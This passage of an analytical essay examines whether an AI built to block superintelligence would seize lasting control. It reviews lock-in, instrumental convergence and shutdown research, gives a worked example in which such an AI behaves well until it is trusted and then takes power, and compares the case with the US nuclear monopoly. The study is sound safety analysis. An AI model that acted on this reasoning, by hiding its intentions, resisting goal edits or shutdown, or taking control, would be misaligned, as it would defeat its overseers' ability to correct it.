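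| Wide, permanent | The blocker can settle any question it cares about. Others decide only what it leaves to them. | Yes, even if it hardly ever intervenes. |

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a narrow proposal to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence while leaving people free to build AI tools. Goertzel's original AI Nanny would have wide powers for a limited time, but his 2012 version might keep them forever.

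A narrow, permanent blocker is probably the hardest kind to maintain, because better algorithms keep adding to what it has to control, though it sounds like the best compromise for anyone who wants no superintelligence at all. If someone also kept renewing the ban, people who set up a narrow, temporary blocker might end up with a wide, permanent one they never chose.

### The lock-in argument

Bostrom worried that a bad singleton might last forever. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel used the term "singleton" to define lock-in: if an AGI singleton has stable values, those values are locked in. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman then argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about how likely this is.

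The argument begins with how an AI could preserve goals. Written goals leave a lot out, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An AI that had learned its founders' wishes in detail could answer such questions. Computers could copy it exactly, and extra copies would protect against errors. If each copy of a stored bit has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. If copies were kept on several continents, only a global disaster could destroy them all.

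An AI whose goals were stored perfectly might still stop acting on them. It has to learn as the world changes, and learning could shift what it wants. The institution could start up a fresh copy for each important decision, or give several copies the same facts in a different order and compare their answers. Fresh copies could also supervise more experienced ones. If some line of thought kept producing disagreement, the institution could forbid it, and in the extreme case stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about preventing this kind of drift, because they can't be sure they have identified every source of it.

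The last part concerns challengers. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could turn against them or refuse to cooperate, but this institution could give all those jobs to loyal AI. It could also watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle space.

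At 2022 prices, such surveillance would cost roughly $700 trillion a year for eight billion people, several times the world's annual output. Eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which Finnveden and colleagues thought probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent, so using them to watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After ten years at those rates, the same surveillance would cost between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AI to make the world much richer, and they think a regime could get by with far less surveillance.

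All of this needs only AI about as capable as people, but a regime that runs on such AI is secure only while nobody has anything much better. Its AI supervisors might not understand what a more capable system was planning, and a rival with a superintelligence might overcome the regime's lead in weapons and factories. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that a dominant institution might have to prohibit every AI superior to its own. The prohibition would also let it rely on slow, heavily tested systems, because no faster competitor could overtake them. So a ban intended to protect humanity from superintelligence would also protect whoever was in power from one of the few challengers that could remove them.

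The power to block superintelligence isn't sufficient for lock-in, because the regime would also need dominance and stable goals. A ban on superintelligence could also be locked in while elections decided everything else. Finnveden and colleagues include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals an institution might preserve, and they say that an institution could resist revolution while letting people change its policies by voting.

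History is only a rough guide to whether such a regime would last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because foreign armies destroyed it, and a world regime would face no foreign armies. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that eliminating ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only about four years. If that is right, rulers who did not age would add little stability by themselves, and the regime's ability to stop rivals and rebels would matter much more.

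Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this century could shape the very long run. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supplied much of the missing analysis the following year. They made a good case that a regime that is already dominant could be extremely stable, but a blocking AI would first have to become dominant.

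### Can a blocker have only one function?

A blocker would be much less worrying if it could only block. Commenters discussed a similar idea in October 2014 on *Superintelligence 7*, by KatjaGrace (2014), a LessWrong reading group post about decisive strategic advantage. One of them, diegocaleiro, suggested that a singleton could specialise in restraining evolutionary pressures "and nothing else", which might protect happiness and perhaps consciousness by preventing the most efficient groups from crowding out everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, replied that a singleton with this limited capacity "would not be very important", and that he wasn't sure what it would mean.

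Christiano was rejecting diegocaleiro's view of how evolution threatens the future, so his reply has little bearing on a singleton that blocks superintelligence. Such a singleton could be very important if superintelligence is as powerful as its critics fear.

In the same thread, TRIZ-Ingenieur argued that even an AI with humane goals would need "strong egoistic traits" to stay ahead of newer AIs, and asked whether people would accept it waging war on a secret project. Sebastian_Hagen answered that its builders could give it values that let human development continue normally except where that development threatened an existential catastrophe. Hagen said the AI could sabotage a dangerous project, or contain what the project produced, by interfering with hardware rather than attacking people. But Hagen had also written that a singleton holds ultimate power in society, however little it uses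 that power.

Both singletons are minimal, but Hagen's could do almost anything and wants to do very little, whereas diegocaleiro's lacks the ability to do more. People might live under either for centuries without noticing the difference. Only diegocaleiro's has a pure veto, and it may not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which requires effective control over major features of the world. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would expand its powers as large bureaucracies tend to. That is fair, since an AI need not have an official's ambitions, but the warning is about what a singleton would want and puts no limit on what it could do.

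A blocker unable to build superintelligence itself could still have a great deal of control over the future, beyond deciding whether superintelligence exists, because the regime Finnveden and colleagues describe doesn't need superintelligence to rule the Earth. But the most it could control is far less than a superintelligence might, since it couldn't use one to remake society or settle other star systems.

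The blocker would be easier to unseat, however. If the ban also applied to the blocker, it would limit the blocker's lead, and a large enough coalition might defeat it with AI just below the forbidden level. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant regime is cybersecurity, because a single attack on such centralised power might do worldwide damage. They also allow for defeat by an alien civilisation, though they think a first encounter is probably billions of years away. A blocker that only delayed superintelligence for thirty years might lose power in many ordinary ways. To call that control over humanity's long-run future, one would need to show that the effects outlasted the blocker.

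### A permanent ban chooses one future

Even an AI that only blocked superintelligence would make a choice for every later generation if its ban were permanent. Tegmark's Gatekeeper is an example.

Tegmark's other futures give a rough idea of how much the Gatekeeper would determine. In Conn's summary, seven of the other eleven seem to depend on superintelligent AI that does more than prevent a second one. The Gatekeeper rules out all seven, including one where an AI dictator runs society fairly well, one where people confine an AI and use it to produce enormous wealth, and one where AI gets rid of humanity. It would still allow a society with no private property and a guaranteed income, a surveillance state, a return to pre-technological life like that of the Amish, or extinction through war or disease.

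These four outcomes are so different that it would be odd to say the Gatekeeper controlled which one happened. But it would have narrowed the possibilities, and nobody born later could widen them again. It is more accurate to say that the Gatekeeper controls one question, whether superintelligence is built, than that it controls the future, even though that question may be the biggest one people ever face.

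The same reasoning applies to building superintelligence, which might be just as irreversible and could also bind everyone who came later, so it would be strange to count only the ban as a choice. Only a temporary ban keeps both possibilities open, provided that it ends.

### When attack is easier than defence

Some central authority may be unavoidable anyway. Suppose that advanced AI makes it cheap to create a weapon that can kill millions of people, and that protection costs far more than an attack because defenders have to cover every weakness. Threats of punishment would deter most people, but if one in a million would use the weapon regardless, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Governments would have to keep the technology away from them in advance. A single country that refused to cooperate could endanger all the others, so whoever enforced the restrictions would need to be stronger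 than anyone who wanted to break them.

If that is right, the world couldn't avoid a concentration of power by doing without a blocking AI. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that any civilisation that wants to prevent its own destruction needs enough surveillance to do so, whether or not it locks in anything else. Bostrom's case for a good singleton is also that independent powers may be unable to solve some problems, such as dangerous arms races. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

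The argument depends on the assumption that at least one such technology exists and that nobody can find an affordable defence against it. Superintelligence could be an example, particularly if better algorithms one day let people build it on ordinary computers. Nobody can establish this in advance, and waiting for proof might mean acting too late, so it is reasonable to take the possibility seriously.

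Even then, the argument supports only the power to suppress a few extremely dangerous activities very reliably. It doesn't justify the authority in favouring its own companies, choosing the values of a successor or deciding how people should live. But the authority may be needed for as long as civilisation lasts, because people may be unable to forget how to build the weapon and may never find a defence against it.

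## Would the AI itself have a reason to seize lasting control?

Even an AI without ambition would have a reason to seek power if power would help it achieve its goal, and power would help it stop everyone in the world from building superintelligence.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from being modified. Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) stated the idea more carefully as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some instrumental goals help with such a wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake) that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it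 suggests an urge. An AI might protect its own survival without feeling any urge to, just as people file tax returns only to avoid trouble.

### What follows from the goal

An AI whose only goal is that no one ever builds superintelligence would have a reason to stay in operation, since others might build one once it was gone. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an AI may care less about the survival of any one copy than about the survival of its goal. If operators turned off one data centre, copies elsewhere might carry on the work.

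The AI has an even stronger reason to keep its goal from changing. If its operators concluded after thirty years that people could now build superintelligence safely, and tried to edit the goal, the AI would judge the edit by its current goal. The edited AI would allow the superintelligence that the current one is trying to prevent, so the current one would have a reason to resist, even if it agreed that the safety research was sound.

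The AI also needs information about every chip, laboratory and researcher that might matter. No amount is clearly enough, because it is trying to confirm that something does *not* exist. It has a similar reason to keep gathering resources. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to gather resources far beyond it, for instance to defend the region better. A ban on superintelligence everywhere isn't limited to any region. A group that settled another star system could build a superintelligence there, so the AI would have to stop people from leaving or follow them.

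One item on Bostrom's list fits this AI less well. He expects many intelligent agents to value making themselves more intelligent, but the "no one" in this AI's goal includes the AI itself. If it isn't yet superintelligent, becoming so would defeat that goal. If the wording were "no one *else*", that limit would disappear, and an AI that could enforce the ban better as a superintelligence would have a reason to become one.

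An AI that took the goal of blocking superintelligence literally could achieve it by killing everyone, because nobody would be left to build one. Any sensible designer would add prohibitions, as Goertzel did with his Nanny's inhibitions, and they would rule this out if they worked. But people's safety would depend entirely on those prohibitions, because nothing in the goal itself protects people.

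### Why the AI might refuse a handover

Goertzel wants his Nanny to give control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. An AI with the simple goal above would have to stop that successor. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an exception to self-preservation: if two AIs have the same goals, the weaker one may destroy itself so that the stronger can take over. A blocker could give way to a better blocker on these grounds if the new one stayed below the threshold, but not to a superintelligence, because its existence would violate the goal they were supposed to share.

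Designers could put a date in the goal, such as "no one builds superintelligence before 2150". The AI would then have no reason to oppose a successor after 2150, but it would have a reason to stop anyone from making the date earlier. It might also obstruct preparations for the successor, because people would have to do most of that work before 2150, and the AI would see an almost finished superintelligence in 2149 as a serious threat to its goal.

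A condition such as "until people can build it safely" is harder still. If the AI counts an unsafe superintelligence as a disaster and gives no credit for a safe one, it will never approve a candidate while any doubt remains, because waiting always looks at least as good. So the designers have to make it value a safe superintelligence. Suppose it counts an unsafe one as 99 times as bad as a safe one is good, and waiting as neutral. It would approve a candidate only if it was more than 99% sure that the candidate was safe, and it might still prefer to wait for better evidence. The designers' choice of ratio before the launch would largely determine whether the handover ever took place.

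An AI might sometimes agree to bind itself to a promise to hand over power. Bostrom notes that an agent can have good reason to change its own final goals to make a commitment others will believe. Governments that would otherwise attack a blocking AI might leave it alone if they could verify that it now valued keeping its promise. But they would need a reliable way to check what an AI values, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

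### A worked example

Power may be useful to an AI but not worth the risk of trying to take it. The following example, in which all the inputs are invented, shows how the length of a ban affects the choice of whether to try.

Suppose a blocking AI cares only about whether the ban lasts for a set number of years. If it stays within its mandate, the ban has a 2% chance of failing each year. If it had full control, the yearly risk would be 0.1%. An attempt to seize control fails 30% of the time, and a failed attempt ends all protection immediately.

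Let p be the yearly risk under the mandate, q the yearly risk under full control, s the chance that an attempt to seize control fails, and T the length of the ban in years. The chance that the ban lasts is:

- (1 − p)ᵀ if the AI stays within its mandate
- (1 − s) × (1 − q)ᵀ if it tries to seize control at the start

| Length of the ban | Stays within its mandate | Tries to seize control |
|---|---|---|
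| 10 years | 82% | 69% |
| 18 years | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| 19 years | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 50 years | 36% | 67% |
| 200 years | 2% | 57% |

Seizing control means accepting a large risk once in order to avoid a smaller one every year. Over ten years that is a bad bargain, and over fifty it is a good one. The two options are equally good when

T = ln(1 − s) ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

which comes to ln 0.7 ÷ ln(0.98 ÷ 0.999), or about 18.6 years. Changing one input at a time moves the crossing point:

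| Input changed | Seizing control becomes better after |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6 years |
| An attempt fails 10% of the time | 5.5 years |
| An attempt fails 50% of the time | 36.1 years |
| An attempt fails 90% of the time | 119.9 years |
| Yearly risk under the mandate is 1% | 39.4 years |
| Yearly risk under the mandate is 5% | 7.1 years |
| Yearly risk under full control is 1% | 35.1 years |
| Yearly risk under full control is 2% | Never |

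Giving the AI wider powers would make a seizure more likely to succeed, even though it might also help the mandate work well and leave the AI less to gain by breaking it. If wider powers cut the yearly risk under the mandate to 1% and the chance of a failed attempt to 10%, the crossing point falls from 18.6 years to 11.6.

The example assumes that a failed attempt to seize control ends all protection. If the operators had a second blocking AI ready to take over under the same mandate, a failed attempt would do less harm to the ban. The ban would then have a 94% chance of lasting ten years if the first AI tried to seize control, against 82% if it stayed within its mandate, and trying would be the better choice for a ban of any length. So a backup could make the AI more willing to rebel, if it cares about the ban and not about who enforces it.

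The AI also doesn't have to act at once. Suppose that after five years of good behaviour its operators trust it more, and an attempt to seize control would then fail only 10% of the time. Waiting until then to try would give a fifty-year ban a 78% chance of lasting, compared with 67% for an immediate attempt. An AI that reasoned like this would behave well at first.

Whether the AI has a reason to seize control also depends on the form of its goal. If it wants as many years without superintelligence as possible, with no final date, it can expect 49 full years by staying within its mandate and 699 by trying to seize control. Trying would serve that goal better even if the attempt failed 95% of the time.

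All of this assumes that the AI cares only about the ban. Suppose it also values obeying its mandate. For the fifty-year ban, it would stay within the mandate if it valued obedience a little over 30% as much as the ban's success. With the original inputs, 56% would be enough for a ban of any length, because the advantage of seizing control never exceeds that. The AI would have to value obedience substantially, though not above everything else, and the builders would have to be confident they had instilled that value.

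### Does power help with almost any goal?

The builders may also fail to give the AI the goal they intended. If nobody knows what goal it will end up with, it matters whether power would be useful to it whatever that goal is. Researchers have tried to settle this with mathematics.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The paper assumes the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. In the main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a state in which it stays shut down forever. The right room offers slightly more options than the left. For any set of rewards that makes going left better, swapping some of the rewards between states makes going right better. Going right is therefore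 the better choice under at least half of the possible arrangements of the same rewards.

In their theorems, "most" refers to arrangements of the rewards. They prove that, under certain symmetries in the environment, keeping options open is optimal for most of these arrangements. They also prove that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown. For example, an agent might be able to remain forever in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If the states' rewards all differ and are shuffled at random, shutdown will have the highest reward only one time in ten.

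The theorems don't establish that such an agent would take over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. The theorems also apply to agents that can observe everything relevant and always act optimally, which no trained AI does.

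Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether counting arrangements of rewards reveals much about real agents. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same kind of counting implies that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it. Developers could then remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or, if a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour to begin with.

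Thorstad also doubts that a trained agent could easily have had any of the rearranged values. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, that isn't a matter of luck, even though some rearrangements of their values would favour crime. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to specify one free of bad incentives.

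In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that power can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because trying takes time and is likely to fail. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and works out which choices those desires would tend to favour. In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

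In more complicated choices, Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or allow her more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. Even the bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette offers more possible later choices, so random desires would usually lead her to play.

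One reply is that control over the future would help with the great majority of random desires, so an agent should gather it early and use it later. In a discussion of the draft, Gallow answered that critics should challenge how he had spread probabilities over Sia's desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. For a blocking AI, an obvious candidate is a distribution centred on desires close to the one its builders tried to instil. Control over potential rivals would help with most of those desires. Gallow's results also support the worry about editing the goal, because desire preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that he finds most plausible.

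*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) makes a more general case for the thesis. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and assumes almost nothing about their values except that they aren't indifferent to everything. If one option lets an agent bring about all the probabilities that another does, and go somewhat beyond them in every direction, an agent with random values will almost certainly choose it. It would even accept a small risk to get it. Tarsney's result therefore shows that agents may make sacrifices for power, which goes beyond showing that power is worth having when it requires no sacrifice, a result Gallow had called uninteresting.

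Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of agent, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent happy with every outcome except one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 rather than 0.11.

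An AI that blocks superintelligence would be content with almost any future that doesn't contain one, so it would mainly want the power to prevent certain outcomes. It would have no reason of its own to decide how people live, but it would have a reason to interfere with anything that made superintelligence more likely, including elections that might end the ban.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about nearly any outcome helps with nearly any goal. It predicts much less in a world like the present one, where no one can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous. A narrow blocker surrounded by powerful states would be in this second situation, but one strong enough to restrain a nuclear power for decades might well have a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney also observes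 that one agent's power need not come at another's expense if they want the same things or defer to each other. A blocking AI can't avoid the conflict, because its job is to take away other people's power to build superintelligence.

Thorstad also objects that the argument for catastrophe works only if agents want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would be useful to him, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Sharadin similarly argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments are incomplete without an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the chance of success promotes a goal, then raising the ban's chance of lasting from 99.90% to 99.91% promotes the AI's goal, but few people would call that a good reason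 to overthrow a government.

Thorstad expects advanced AI to share this kind of restraint. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence about what an AI would do if it really had the power, since a model can describe a value correctly without acting on it. But Thorstad's basic point is right, and it matches the worked example, where an AI with a strong enough commitment to its mandate wouldn't seize control. If a blocking AI does have a reason to seize power, that reason could come from its assigned goal rather than from strange or random values, if the builders instil that goal but not enough else.

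### Designs meant to remove the incentive

Gallow gives an example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Seeking power would only delay the delivery. This suggests giving a blocking AI a long series of small tasks, none of which would be worth seizing power for, rather than one large goal. For example, it might list the ships most likely to be carrying undeclared chips, then stop and wait for the next request.

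Opponents, however, don't stop between requests. A state hiding a project can move it while officials read the last report, and it may learn to disguise the project from the particular questions they ask. This would tempt the operators to let the AI choose its next task and keep its own long-term plan, which would give it a standing goal again. Giving the AI only limited tasks is probably still the most promising of these designs, but it works by leaving the strategy, and therefore the power, with people.

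Another idea is to limit how much success the AI wants. Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips shows why this is harder than it sounds. After making them, the AI could keep recounting them, gathering more resources each time to become slightly more certain of the total. It has no reason to stop as long as checking doesn't use up anything it cares about. The problem is worse for a ban, which is harder to verify than a paperclip count because nobody can inspect every place where a secret project might be.

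The builders could instead set a target, such as an 80% chance that the ban lasts, and tell the AI to do nothing more once it reaches that. With the inputs in the worked example, this works for a ten-year ban, because staying within the mandate gives an 82% chance. For a fifty-year ban, neither option reaches 80%, so the builders must also specify what the AI should do when it can't meet the target. Telling it to get as close as it can would favor seizing control. Clever opponents also keep lowering the AI's chance of success, so a target that seemed modest at launch might later require drastic action. A heavy penalty for using resources would restrain the AI, but its opponents would then know how many resources they had to make it use before it gave up.

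Short mandates remove much of the incentive to seize control in the worked example, where the AI does better to obey for up to 18 years. But the AI's goal has to end with the mandate. An AI with a ten-year mandate that wants the ban to last for fifty will take all fifty into account, especially if it expects the operators not to renew its mandate. If its goal does end after ten years, it has no reason to hold power afterwards, but it also has no reason to care what it leaves behind. It might wreck the world's chip factories in the final year because the later damage wouldn't count toward its goal. Since a ban may have to last for decades, the operators would need a series of blocking AIs. At each change, the old one would have to leave without weakening the new one, and opponents would know the date in advance.

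The most studied approach is to make an AI indifferent to being shut down. Soares and colleagues named the "shutdown problem" in 2015. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes it as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence the button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. He also found that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice. This is a problem for a blocking AI because it has to care about results decades away.

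Thornley's solution is to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would rather do ten years of good work than ten years of bad work, but has no preference between running for ten years and running for fifty. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proves that, with some further conditions, it would ignore its chances of running for longer or shorter when deciding what to do. He and his colleagues have also trained simple agents in small grid worlds to collect coins effectively while showing little preference about how long they ran.

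If this works for advanced AI, a blocker's operators could turn it off when they wanted to, which would be a major gain. Unfortunately, enemies such as a rival state might also reach the shutdown button and end the ban, and an AI that gave no weight to how long it ran would have little reason to stop them. People or a separate security system could guard the button, but they would then be doing part of the blocker's job. Alternatively, the AI could resist only *unauthorised* shutdown. It would then have to decide who was authorised after a coup, a disputed election or the theft of a password, and an AI with a reason to keep running might decide that its operators had become the attackers.

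An AI indifferent to being shut down would still have some reason to seek power. More chips and more control over rivals would help it block superintelligence while it was running, so it might want them. It might even become bolder, because the threat of being shut down after a failed attempt to gain power would no longer deter it.

### Would a safe blocker need the same solution as a safe superintelligence?

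In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that an uncontrolled leap to vastly superhuman AI could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They object that making Goertzel's kind of nanny AI safe would be much the same problem as making superhuman AI safe.

The designs above give this objection a good deal of support. A blocking AI that acts on its own has to accept correction from its operators while resisting everyone else. It has to leave people alone even when interfering with them would make the ban more secure, and hand over power to a successor that its own goal would lead it to oppose. These would all be serious problems for a superintelligence too. Prohibitions don't avoid them, because the AI has to interpret each prohibition correctly in situations its builders never imagined, and its goal gives it a reason to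 look for loopholes.

If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, much of the case for a superintelligent nanny disappears. The nanny is supposed to give people time to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, but by the time anyone could build the nanny safely, people would already have most of the solution. Building a nanny instead would postpone the benefits of superintelligence. They might still have reasons to wait, such as a fear that less careful developers would ignore the solution, or a wish to decide democratically what kind of superintelligence to build.

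The objection is weaker against a blocker that is less capable and doesn't improve itself. Turchin reports Alex Mennen's suggestion that such an AI should be easier to align, because people can monitor its goals more easily and its interpretation of them will stray less from their own. In a weaker system, people might also be able to notice and correct a mistake that would be fatal in a superintelligence. A partial solution to the alignment problem could be good enough for a limited blocker before it was for anything more powerful. This advantage shrinks as the blocker's opponents become more capable, because the blocker has to keep up with them.

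Turchin sums up the difficulty by saying that AGI must exist and not exist at the same time, because people need something that powerful to stop dangerous projects but can't safely build it. His narrow AI Police would have no goals of their own and so no reason to seize lasting control, though the people who gave them orders might have one.

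## Would the people in charge of it give the power back?

Suppose the blocking AI does exactly what its operators tell it to do and never resists shutdown. It would stand down on the agreed date if they gave the order, but they might not give it. They could renew the ban whenever it was about to expire, use the AI for things outside its mandate, or end the ban early to launch a superintelligence they chose.

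### What might hold people back

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. He lists several factors that might stop a human organisation from doing so, and argues that these might do less to stop an AI with its own goals. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* restates his arguments about risk, coordination and cost.

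People's aims are usually bounded. Few people would bet everything they own on a 50% chance of doubling it, and a state wouldn't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of getting ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so anyone who cared only about the average would accept them if the odds improved slightly. Most people would still refuse, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI might value every extra unit of resources as much as the last, in which case it would take bets that a government would refuse.

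People also don't always look for the option with the best expected result. They settle for something good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think somebody in their position should. A general who sees himself as a servant of the constitution may never work out what he could gain from a coup. People also hesitate to take an irreversible step that nobody has tried before, because they are unsure how it will turn out. Even successful revolutions often disappoint their leaders. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly and hesitate less.

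People who try to keep the power also have to trust their accomplices. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 people, 60 of whom could seize power and shut out the other 40. But 35 of those 60 could then shut out the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could shut out the other 15. Anyone invited to join the first plot has to consider that a later one might shut them out, so most of the group has a reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that is a single unified agent would not face this problem because it has no factions.

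Taking over the world has usually meant doing great harm. Bostrom contrasts nuclear conquest with a case where one country's lead is so large that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anybody. He expects the second to be much more tempting. If the country used its lead to set up a fair and representative world government, he isn't sure there would even be a good moral objection.

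The operators of an obedient blocking AI fall between Bostrom's two cases. They would still have human aims and scruples, but the AI could weaken the other restraints by forecasting the results of a takeover, doing the work of accomplices they would otherwise have to trust, and disabling their opponents with little bloodshed.

The restraints on Bostrom's list also concern taking power, and operators who had run a blocking AI for thirty years would already have a great deal of it. Some of those restraints would then discourage them from returning it, because giving up the AI would now be the irreversible step that nobody had tried before. A temporary ban could become permanent even if none of the people in charge were ambitious. Cautious leaders who weren't sure the world was ready would renew it, and a divided committee that couldn't agree on a successor might renew it by default.

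### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the period from the first American nuclear test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its position was strong in other ways too. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a Europe in ruins, a Britain close to financial crisis and a Soviet Union busy with reconstruction.

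Some people wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, at times supported attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. Gentile writes that the idea of a preventive war became widespread and influenced military planning. Its supporters were often cryptic because the idea went against a powerful American ideal of never striking first. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008) suggests that "preemption" may apply when war is coming anyway, whereas a preventive war is a choice of war over peace. Most attacks by a blocking AI would be preventive in this sense, since a half-finished AI project isn't about to attack anyone.

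The United States tried threats on a small scale. At a reception during a conference in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls this a "crude sortie into atomic diplomacy". The conference ended without agreement.

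In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the United States would have surrendered its bombs. The permanent members of the Security Council would also have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so none could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would easily be outvoted, and rejected the plan.

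American Scientist puts some of the blame on Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the proposal. Truman needed someone whom conservative senators would trust, but Baruch's changes made it easier for Molotov to refuse. Molotov said the plan would secure "a veiled monopoly for the United States". The Soviet counter-proposal had no provision for inspections, and Truman wouldn't "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm. Each side wanted proof that the other couldn't cheat before it gave anything up. Both objections were reasonable, and a blocking AI's operators would probably hear and make similar ones.

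Domestic politics made agreement harder. In their book, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that pursuing it would be political suicide, especially after the public learned about Soviet atomic spies. Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against the Soviet Union, and would stop at nothing to build his own.

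The United States never launched the preventive war, and one reason may be that it had so few atomic bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), counts two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. None was ready to drop, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days.

Such a small stockpile probably did not give the United States a decisive advantage. In the reading group run by KatjaGrace, JoshuaFox suggested that the country could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. Lumifer seems right about at least the first years, when an attack would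 have used up the whole stockpile and left the Soviet army in the middle of Europe.

Truman's own reluctance was another reason. According to a history excerpted by CrimeReads, he kept saying that he had ordered the use of the bomb once and didn't want to do so again, "ever". He often said this when military control of the weapons came up. When David Lilienthal, chairman of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, told him the commission didn't want to use them either, Truman answered that this was why he believed in a civilian commission. Military leaders felt differently. At almost the same time, the secretary of the army was pressing for a high-level decision on whether the country intended to use atomic weapons in a war.

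American leaders may also have thought they had longer than they did, which would have given them little reason to hurry. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* (Stanford University Press), most experts expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build an atomic bomb, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, guessed around twenty.

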